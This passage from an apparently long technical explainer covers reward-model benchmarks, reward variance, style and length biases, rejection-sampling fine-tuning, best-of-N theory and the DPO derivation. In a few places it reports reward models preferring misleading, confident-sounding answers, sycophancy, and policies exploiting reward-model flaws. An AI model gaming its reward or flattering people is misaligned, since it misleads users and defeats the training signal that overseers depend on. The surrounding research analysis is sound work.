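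Leading models scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B fell from 93.1% to 73.1%. Some of this drop comes from the format. A model that beats each wrong answer 93% of the time will beat all three only 81% of the time if its errors are independent, which could account for about 12 of the 20 points. The rest presumably reflects harder or less familiar material.

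RewardBench 2 also separates some models that score about the same on RewardBench. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) lists two versions of RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter judge, that scored 83.5% and 82.3% on RewardBench. On RewardBench 2, the first scored 48.7% and the second 61.4%.

The highest score Malik and colleagues reported on RewardBench 2 was 84.1%, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open scalar model. It beat much larger general-purpose models prompted as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%. It scored 98.4% at judging whether responses stay on topic, but only 66.3% at judging whether they follow precise instructions, which a program can often check more reliably. In 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 86.8% when given Yue and colleagues' domain instructions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* database, which holds results for 188 systems, still lists RewardBench 2 as unsaturated.

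### Do benchmark scores predict better responses?

The answer depends on how developers use the reward model. Malik and colleagues first tested best-of-N sampling. They generated 16 responses to each prompt with Tülu 3 8B after SFT, used each of 113 reward models to select one, and scored the selected responses on seven standard tests. These scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores, so the benchmark is a good guide for best-of-N sampling.

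Benchmark scores were much weaker predictors of results in reinforcement learning. The team ran PPO with 17 reward models, each time starting from the same SFT model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The worst reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8% to 68.5% all raised the average to about 60, roughly what DPO achieved with the same preference data.

Some of the top-scoring reward models did much worse than this. They were built on a different model from the policy, such as Llama Instruct instead of Tülu, or were trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise teams to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

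The original RewardBench was even less reliable for this purpose. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. Reinforcement learning makes responses more probable if they score above the policy's average and less probable if they score below it. When all the likely responses get nearly the same score, training changes the policy slowly.

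Their measure of this is *reward variance*, which is half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses sampled from the policy:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Suppose a policy produces three responses with equal probability and almost never produces a fourth, which is gibberish.

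| Response | True quality | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.8 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Weak | 0.0 | 0.98 | 0.0 |
| Gibberish | −1.0 | −1.00 | −1.0 |

Model A ranks every response correctly, but nearly all of its reward range separates gibberish from the rest, and the policy rarely writes gibberish. Model B ranks the middling response above the best one but scores the weak response clearly lower. For the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable number per response, a small training step with model B raises true quality about 40 times as much as the same step with model A. With enough training, model A does better, because model B steers the policy towards the middling response.

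Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. However accurate the reward model is, the time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance a thousandfold therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models work well for training and others don't, so the theorem doesn't imply that accurate models work badly.

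The team then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with several reward models. It used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. One reward model ranked every pair exactly as ArmoRM did, but gave scores that were closer together. Pythia improved much more slowly with this reward model than with others that ranked only about 60–66% of Pythia's own response pairs correctly. For the first couple of epochs, some imperfect reward models worked better than ArmoRM itself.

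Across the reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch. Accuracy correlated at −0.40, though the artificial teacher with compressed scores contributed to that negative figure. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy becomes more important as training goes on, because longer training with an imperfect reward model can eventually lower true quality.

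This theory helps explain the PPO results. Reward variance depends on both the policy and the reward model, so a reward model that works well for training one policy can work poorly for another. Best-of-N sampling uses only the reward model's ranking of responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

One practical way to improve a reward model may be to train it on pairs sampled from the policy itself. When Razin and colleagues used such pairs in place of a standard dataset, reward variance doubled from 0.31 to 0.63, and accuracy on the policy's own responses rose from 59% to 66%. Accuracy on the standard dataset fell from 76% to 63%, so a team that looked only at that figure would have chosen the reward model that was worse for training the policy.

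### Length, formatting and confident tone

A reward model can also score well because it favors the style of the correct responses rather than their content. RM-Bench, another test with known right answers, varies style separately from content. On its easy level, the correct response is longer or more elaborately formatted, and on its hard level, the wrong response is. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces the scores of many models, and the table lists some of them alongside Malik and colleagues' results.

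| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 97.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 91.9% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 75.3% | 88.9% | 42.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7% | 91.5% | 67.8% |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1 | 72.5% | 92.4% | 45.5% |

Both 27-billion-parameter models did worse than guessing when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. One of them has almost the same RewardBench 2 score as a 3-billion-parameter model that is far less sensitive to style, so a team would need to check for this bias separately.

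Length could also sway early AI judges. The MT-bench study took 23 answers containing lists and added a reworded copy of each list, making the answers longer but no more informative. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded answer higher in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. The judges also favoured whichever answer came first. When two answers were very similar, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. A simple precaution is to run the judge in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts match.

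There is less evidence on whether reward models favor a confident tone. Anthropic's reward model chose correctly in 86% of a set of comparisons on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In its three most confident errors, it scored a misleading but sophisticated-sounding answer above an admission of ignorance. The training data may have contributed, since crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Lambert considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy.

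Better training data seems to improve reward models most. Skywork's earlier reward model on Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.3% on RM-Bench's hard level, and its V2 successor on the same base scored 86.5%. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the V2 work as an advance in scaling preference data. By comparison, the debiasing method in *Patterning in Practice* raised one model's hard score by 10.2 points, to 52.6%.

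Another option is to clean the labels. For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA had three to five people judge most pairs, kept the three most similar judgements, and discarded pairs on which people still disagreed widely or had no overall preference. Agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Much of that rise is automatic, because the team removed the disagreements. But clean data can also produce better models. Llama 3 70B scored at most 60% on Chat-Hard when trained on any of three older datasets, and over 80% when trained on HelpSteer2.

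Discarding low-confidence labels made reward models less accurate in OpenAI's summarisation project, even though those labels were less useful than confident ones. Filtering probably helps only when enough data remains afterwards.

### One score for people who disagree

Filtering also treats disagreement as a mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that annotators favoured opposite responses in 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Most of these disagreements came from differences in taste or in how people read the request. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements they analysed, and factual or other errors in only 14%. In one pair, the responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long.

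A single score per response represents disagreement between people poorly. Two responses can get equal scores whether everyone is indifferent or half of people strongly prefer each one. In practice, reward models often favour one response even when people overall do not. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 gave its favoured response an average 84% chance of winning when annotators agreed on a winner, and still 76% when most of them called the pair a tie.

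Comparisons also record which response people prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it. If 60 users find response A slightly better and 40 find it far worse, A wins most comparisons, although B might serve the group better on average. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that Bradley–Terry training on such mixed data ranks responses by how often they win, not by their average value to people.

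One approach is to predict separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence, but developers usually combine these into one score. Zhang and colleagues instead trained reward models on every annotator's judgement to predict a distribution of scores. These models were better at distinguishing pairs that annotators disagreed about from pairs they agreed about. Their AUROC was 0.16 higher, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

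Some distributional models assume a bell curve, which has a single peak and can't represent a group split between high and low ratings. The diffusion model avoids this assumption. It starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt and response, until a score remains. Repeating the process gives a sample of scores that can have several peaks. In tests against repeated human ratings, samples with several peaks became more common as disagreement among the ratings grew.

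Reinforcement learning still needs one number for each response. Developers can average the sampled scores, or use a more cautious estimate that is lower when those scores vary widely. With the average, a large benefit to some users can outweigh a loss to others, while the cautious estimate favours responses that few people would dislike.

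## How does rejection sampling improve a model?

The simplest way to train with a reward model or verifier is to filter the policy's own responses and run SFT on the best. This avoids both weaknesses of SFT on human-written answers: nobody has to write a good response, as Patel points out in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), and the model trains on text like its own.

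In *Rejection Sampling*, Lambert describes the method as one of the most widely used and least documented in preference training. The name is also confusing because people use it for a statistical procedure, best-of-N sampling, and fine-tuning on filtered responses.

### One name for three procedures

In statistics, rejection sampling is a way to draw from a distribution $p$ that is hard to sample directly, with the help of a distribution $q$ that is easy to sample. The statistician finds a number $M$ large enough that $M q(y)$ is at least $p(y)$ for every $y$, draws a $y$ from $q$, and accepts it with probability

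$$\frac{p(y)}{M\,q(y)}$$

The accepted samples follow $p$ exactly. Suppose $q$ gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the target $p$ gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then $M$ is 1.8, and the procedure accepts A every time and B one time in nine.

For a language model, $q$ can be the reference model and $p$ the policy that makes the best trade between reward and the KL penalty. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, show that the acceptance probability is then

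$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the candidates. Take four responses with rewards of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. At β = 0.5, the procedure accepts them with probabilities of 1, 0.45, 0.67 and 0.37. At β = 0.1, the last three fall to 0.02, 0.14 and 0.01.

As β approaches zero, the procedure keeps only the highest-scoring response and becomes best-of-N sampling. In language-model papers, "rejection sampling" usually means this or keeping the top few of N responses. Best-of-N sampling relies entirely on the reward model's top choice, while a larger β also keeps some lower-scoring responses in case the scores are wrong. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning then adds a training step that changes the model itself.

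### The fine-tuning loop

A typical loop runs as follows.

1. Choose the prompts. Reusing those from SFT is simplest, though Lambert warns that it can cause some overfitting.
2. Sample N responses to each prompt from the current model. Lambert suggests 10 to 30 or more, at a temperature between 0.7 and 1.0. Temperature controls randomness: a low setting favours the likeliest tokens, and a high one gives more varied responses.
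3. Score every response with a reward model or a verifier.
4. Select the responses to keep.
5. Fine-tune the starting model on them with the ordinary SFT loss.
6. Stop, or sample again from the improved model and repeat.

The gains from this loop may come from something other than the reward model, such as extra training on familiar prompts. As a control, Lambert suggests fine-tuning a second model on the same number of responses, picked at random. If the model trained on the selected responses doesn't outperform the one trained on random responses, the reward model's scores aren't adding useful information.

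### Which responses to keep

The selection step involves a real choice. Lambert illustrates it with these rewards for four responses to each of five prompts:

| Prompt | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Developers can keep the best response to each prompt, the best five of all 20, or every response above some threshold, such as 0.6.

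| Rule | Responses kept | Average reward | Prompts left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best per prompt | 5 | 0.76 | None |
| Best five overall | 5 | 0.78 | Prompt 5 |
| Reward of at least 0.6 | 8 | 0.71 | None |

Choosing the five best responses overall gives a slightly higher average, but it takes two responses to prompt 3 and none to prompt 5. If prompt 5 is harder, the training data leaves out the prompt where the model most needs improvement. A threshold can have the same effect. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.75 leaves only three responses and drops prompts 1 and 5.

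Bradley–Terry training allows a reward model to shift all of a prompt's scores by the same amount, which also doesn't affect selection per prompt. If the model added 0.5 to every score for prompt 5, at least three of that prompt's four responses would rank in the top five overall, and all four would pass the 0.6 threshold. Verifiers don't have this problem, because "correct" means the same thing for every prompt.

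### What the best of N gains

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^N$. With $p = 0.2$ and $N = 8$, this is $1-0.8^8$, or 83%.

Reward-model scores are continuous, so the relevant measure is how far the best score lies above the average. If scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 samples is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The table gives both results for other values of N.

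| N | At least one success, p = 0.2 | At least one success, p = 0.01 | Average best score, in standard deviations | Maximum win rate | Maximum KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 59% | 4% | 1.03 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 83% | 8% | 1.42 | 89% | 1.20 |
| 16 | 97% | 15% | 1.77 | 94% | 1.84 |
| 64 | almost 100% | 47% | 2.34 | 98% | 3.17 |

Returns diminish quickly as the number of samples grows. Going from 16 samples to 64 takes four times as much compute and adds 0.57 standard deviations. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, even a set of 64 samples will more often than not contain no correct solution.

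The win rate in the table is the chance that the best of N responses outscores one fresh response from the same model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this rate is at most N/(N + 1), because each of the N + 1 independent responses is equally likely to be the best, and N of them are in the best-of-N group. The win rate is based on the reward model's scores, so people may well see a smaller improvement.

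The last column shows how far best-of-N sampling can move the distribution of responses away from the reference model. Let $u$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score below the one selected. If the model hardly ever writes the same response twice, best-of-N makes a response at rank $u$ more likely by a factor of $N u^{N-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor. For the selected response, $\log u$ averages −1/N, which gives

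$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{BoN}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

At N = 16 the limit is 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84 nats (the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms). Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound, and that the true divergence can be much lower. If a model has two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, however many samples it draws, while the formula's value keeps growing with N. The formula therefore approximates the divergence well for long, varied responses but poorly for multiple-choice answers.

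*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound under more general conditions. It also bounds the divergence in the opposite direction by N − 1 − log N, which is 12.2 at N = 16. This bound is much larger because best-of-N sampling almost never returns the low-scoring responses that the reference model often generates.

### Moving the gain into the weights

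Fine-tuning on the winners tries to produce a model that writes such responses at the first attempt. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, worked out at Google DeepMind what this training aims at. Best-of-N sampling turns out to be the exact solution to a familiar problem, reward minus a KL penalty, with two substitutions. The reward is roughly $\log u$, the logarithm of a response's rank among the reference model's responses, and the penalty's strength is

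$$\beta = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

At N = 16, β is about 0.067. The SFT loss contains no KL term, but N similarly limits how far the target moves from the reference model, and a smaller N keeps it closer.

Because this reward is the logarithm of a response's percentile rank, moving from the 1st percentile to the 50th adds 3.9, while moving from the 50th to the 99th adds only 0.7. Best-of-N therefore does more to avoid bad responses than to seek out exceptional ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this, along with using the ranks of the scores rather than their sizes, makes flaws in the reward model harder to exploit.

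Repeating the loop compounds the improvement. Taking the best of $N$ samples from a model that already imitates best-of-$N$ is equivalent to taking the best of $N^2$ from the original model, and $M$ rounds are equivalent to taking the best of $N^M$. Three rounds with four samples each would match best-of-64 while generating 12 responses per prompt instead of 64. This assumes that every round of training copies its target perfectly, which real training doesn't do. Still, *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) gives the same reason for iterating, which is that a single round can make the model only as good as best-of-$N$ from its starting point.

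SFT may not be the best way to train a model to imitate best-of-N. A model that can't match best-of-N exactly will spread its probability over everything best-of-N might produce, including some mediocre responses. On a summarisation task with N = 8, Sessa and colleagues got higher-ranked responses by adding a second loss that penalises the model for writing responses best-of-N would rarely return. This loss requires a reinforcement-learning style of update, which makes the method more complicated.

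If the finished product will use best-of-N, training can take that selection step into account. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that SFT on the best of 16 responses improved the best-of-N accuracy of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on competition mathematics, but that accounting for the later selection during training improved it more. A model trained this way can produce riskier responses, since only one of the N needs to be good.

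### Early versions of the loop

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced the present form of the loop in *STaR* (2022). They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning for thousands of questions. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process with the new model until the results stopped improving. On a test of common sense, the final model scored 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model about 30 times larger.

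*RAFT* (2023) applied the loop to reward-model scores. It needs less GPU memory than PPO because sampling and training happen at different times, and developers can inspect the filtered data for signs that responses are exploiting flaws in the reward model. A related method, ReST, kept every response above a score threshold. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplified ReST and recast it as expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between two steps. Here, one step generates and weights responses, and the other fits the model to them.

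*Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "rejection sampling fine-tuning", or RFT. The Alibaba team sampled 100 solutions to each question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and discarded those with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic. To avoid training on near-copies, it kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 35.9% after SFT to 41.7% with RFT. Even three samples per question raised accuracy by about two points. Meta and DeepSeek have since used versions of this method to train released models.

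### Which objective the filter climbs

When the reward is simply correct or incorrect, it is possible to say exactly what the filter optimises. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, start from the probability $p$ that the model answers a given prompt correctly. If developers average the SFT gradient over a prompt's correct responses, the update follows the gradient of $\log p$:

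$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big|\, y \text{ is correct}\big]$$

Rejection sampling supplies the right-hand side, because the responses that pass the verifier are samples from the model conditioned on being correct. If developers instead keep every correct response and weight each equally, prompts with more correct responses have more influence, and the update follows the gradient of $p$ itself.

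The two objectives weight improvements differently. Raising a success rate from 0.1 to 0.2 increases $p$ by as much as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9, but the first change increases $\log p$ by 0.69 and the second by only 0.12. Maximising $\log p$ therefore gives more weight to prompts on which the model still does badly.

That preference is limited in practice, because a prompt with no correct samples contributes nothing. With N samples per prompt, Davis and Recht's result implies that the weight on a small increase in $p$ is $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$, which can't exceed N. The table shows this weight for N = 8. Keeping all correct responses instead gives every prompt weight 1.

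| Success rate | Chance of at least one correct response | Weight with averaging per prompt | Weight under an exact log objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 7.7 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | almost 100% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | almost 100% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Easy prompts can dominate the training data because they yield more correct responses. With eight samples per prompt, a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time yields about seven correct responses on average, while one that it solves 10% of the time yields fewer than one. Keeping only one correct response per prompt reduces this imbalance, though the hardest prompts still drop out most of the time.

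Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm to $p$. A model flexible enough to answer everything correctly would reach the same optimum under both, so the choice affects only the path of training and the results for models that must do worse on some prompts to improve on others. The extra weight on rare successes could do harm, because some of them are lucky guesses or match a wrong answer key. The mathematics also describes a single update on fresh samples, whereas in the usual batch loop the model takes many steps on the same responses, and the match becomes less close as its weights change. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that also learns from incorrect responses, corresponds to a different function of $p$, roughly the arcsine of its square root.

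### Lost variety and discarded failures

Filtering can only reinforce what the model already produces, and it tends to narrow that range. Yuan and colleagues saw this when rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) failed to improve the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA, even though that model solved its training questions far more often than the 7-billion-parameter one.

| Model | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after RFT | Correct solutions out of 100 | Distinct solutions |
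|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The larger model had overfitted its training questions and kept writing the same few solutions. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 increased the number of distinct solutions per question from 2.78 to 4.77, though the model produced slightly fewer correct solutions overall. Pooling samples from several models worked better, raising LLaMA-7B's accuracy to 49.3% and more than doubling the gain from its own samples.

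The model also learns nothing from problems it fails to solve. Zelikman and colleagues found that STaR stalled for this reason. To fix this, they showed the model the right answer, asked for reasoning that leads to it, and then removed the hint from the training example. This adds hard problems to the training data, but it may also reward reasoning made up to fit a known answer.

Rejected responses can also be paired with better ones for training. Liu, Zhao and colleagues sampled 64 responses, accepted eight by the statistical procedure, and had a reward model label pairs of those eight. They then trained on the pairs with DPO's loss and compared this method with several alternatives on a 770-million-parameter model. The scores measure how often another language model preferred the trained model's response to the dataset's reference response.

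| Training data | Forum-post summaries | Assistant dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Best response only (RAFT) | 53.8% | 25.0% |
| Responses above a threshold (ReST) | 34.4% | 15.6% |
| Existing human preference pairs | 67.7% | 24.0% |
| Pairs sampled from the SFT model | 69.0% | 39.6% |
| Pairs from statistical rejection sampling | 71.9% | 41.0% |

RAFT and the method that trains on pairs from the SFT model both start from that model's own samples. Learning from the comparison between samples instead of the winner alone added about 15 points on each task, and statistical rejection sampling added another one to three. The benefit of statistical rejection sampling was larger in human evaluation, where raters shown three summaries chose the one from that method 48% of the time and the one from the model trained on the SFT model's pairs only 10%. RAFT and ReST ran for a single round here, so the comparison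 doesn't show how well they would do with more rounds.

Reward-informed fine-tuning (RIFT) learns from wrong answers without forming pairs. The obvious approach is to multiply each response's log-probability by its reward, so that training raises the probability of correct responses and lowers that of incorrect ones. But the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training could thus reduce the loss forever by making one bad response ever less likely, and damage the model along the way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, keep the logarithm for correct responses and use the plain probability for incorrect ones:

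$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RIFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}\big[r \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{incorrect}}\big[r\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

A correct response receives a reward of 1 and an incorrect one receives −0.2, so an incorrect response can change the loss by at most 0.2. The Huawei team sampled eight responses to each of 3,000 competition problems and trained four small models. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

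| Model | Before training | SFT on reference solutions | RFT | DPO | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 22.5% | 24.3% | 25.6% | 31.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.0% | 28.4% | 45.8% | 40.7% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5% | 33.4% | 42.4% | 41.6% | 44.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43.0% | 21.3% | 37.9% | 42.8% | 44.0% |

RFT beat SFT on the reference solutions in every row, which supports the case for training on a model's own text. But the last model had already learned to reason at length, and fine-tuning it on its own correct answers lowered its score by five points.

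RIFT led throughout, but its lead over RFT varied widely. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it was 11.4 points in this experiment and under two points with a different set of problems. The lead tended to be larger where more problems had both correct and incorrect samples. Some of it may also come from the training settings, because the team used a learning rate five times as high for RFT as for RIFT. The memory results are clearer. For the smallest Qwen model, peak memory use was 20 GB for RIFT, 18 GB for RFT and 43 GB for DPO.

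The same experiments give some evidence that RFT reduces the variety of a model's answers. Qwen3-1.7B answered more questions correctly on average after RFT than after DPO, but it was slightly less likely to produce at least one correct answer in eight attempts (55.6% versus 56.7%).

Discarding failures is especially wasteful for software agents, since a failed run may contain dozens of sensible steps and one bad edit. In one public collection of about 25,000 runs, 61% failed to fix the bug. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues at JetBrains (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 5,000 failed and 5,000 successful runs from this collection. They used Claude 4 Sonnet to mark the harmful steps in the failed runs, then masked those steps during training, much as developers mask the user's messages in SFT. Qwen still sees each mistake as context and learns from the recovery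 that follows, but it doesn't learn to repeat the mistake.

| Training data | Bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.0% |
| All runs | 28.5% |
| Successful runs only (RFT) | 30.9% |
| Successful runs, plus failed runs with harmful steps masked | 32.2% |

The gain over RFT is small but probably real, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 2.3 points. Most of the improvement over the starting model came simply from imitating a stronger agent's runs. Training on failed runs alone, with nothing masked, brought the model to about 28.5%.

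Labelling the failed runs cost $660, and the labels were often wrong. On 444 steps that people had also checked, the critic flagged 28% of the harmful ones, and about 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. When the team masked steps in the successful runs as well, the score fell to 29.4%. The critic's false positives may have masked useful steps in runs that had passed the tests.

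## How does direct preference optimisation work without a reward model?

DPO needs no separate reward model because the RLHF objective, reward minus a KL penalty, has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned that solution into a loss on preference pairs.

### From the objective to the loss

A reward $r$ is the same as $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, so for a single prompt the reward and the penalty fit into one logarithm:

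$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The bottom of the fraction is not a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing by their sum, $Z(x)$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

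The objective then equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term depends only on the reward and the reference model, so it is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ maximises the objective.

In the earlier toy case, response A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies A's probability by $e^2$, or 7.39, and leaves B's unchanged. The sum $Z$ is 4.19, so the best policy gives A a probability of 0.88.

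Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens each. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem by solving the formula for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the toy case, the first term is 0.28 for A and −0.72 for B, and the second is 0.72 for both. The totals are 1 for A and 0 for B, as expected. The gap of 1 comes entirely from the first term, because the second is the same for every response to a prompt.

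The Bradley–Terry probability that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on this gap. When the expression for the reward goes into that formula, the two $Z$ terms cancel. What remains contains only the policy and the reference model. Write $\ell(y)$ for a response's log-ratio, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is the number of nats that training has added to its log-probability. The usual logarithm of the labels' probability then gives the DPO loss:

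$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l) \sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell(y_w) - \beta\,\ell(y_l)\big)\big]$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with β times a log-ratio in place of each score, so the policy contains an implicit reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that this form can express any Bradley–Terry reward up to a constant for each prompt. Such a constant changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

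The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, more strongly when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly. The weight on a pair is $\beta\sigma(-m)$, where the margin $m$ is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. When Rafailov and colleagues left out the $\sigma(-m)$ factor, the model could degenerate.

Suppose β is 0.1 and, relative to the reference model, training has raised the chosen response's log-probability by 2 nats and lowered the rejected response's by 3. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474.

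| Change in chosen response (nats) | Change in rejected response (nats) | Margin | Loss | σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| −4 | −9 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |

### When both responses become less likely

In the third row, the chosen response has become 55 times less likely and the rejected one about 8,100 times less likely. The loss is the same as in the second row because it depends only on the difference between the two changes.

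The probability of chosen responses can fall during training, which is called likelihood displacement. Probabilities must add up to 1, so other responses become more likely, and the loss doesn't determine which. Reinforcement learning has a check on this, because a bad response that becomes common will turn up among the policy's samples and get a low score. Standard DPO has no such samples. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fall on test data too.

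Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, reproduced the effect in about the simplest setting possible. In each run, they trained a model with DPO on one prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and one pair of single-token answers. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred token | Other tokens that rose |
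|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
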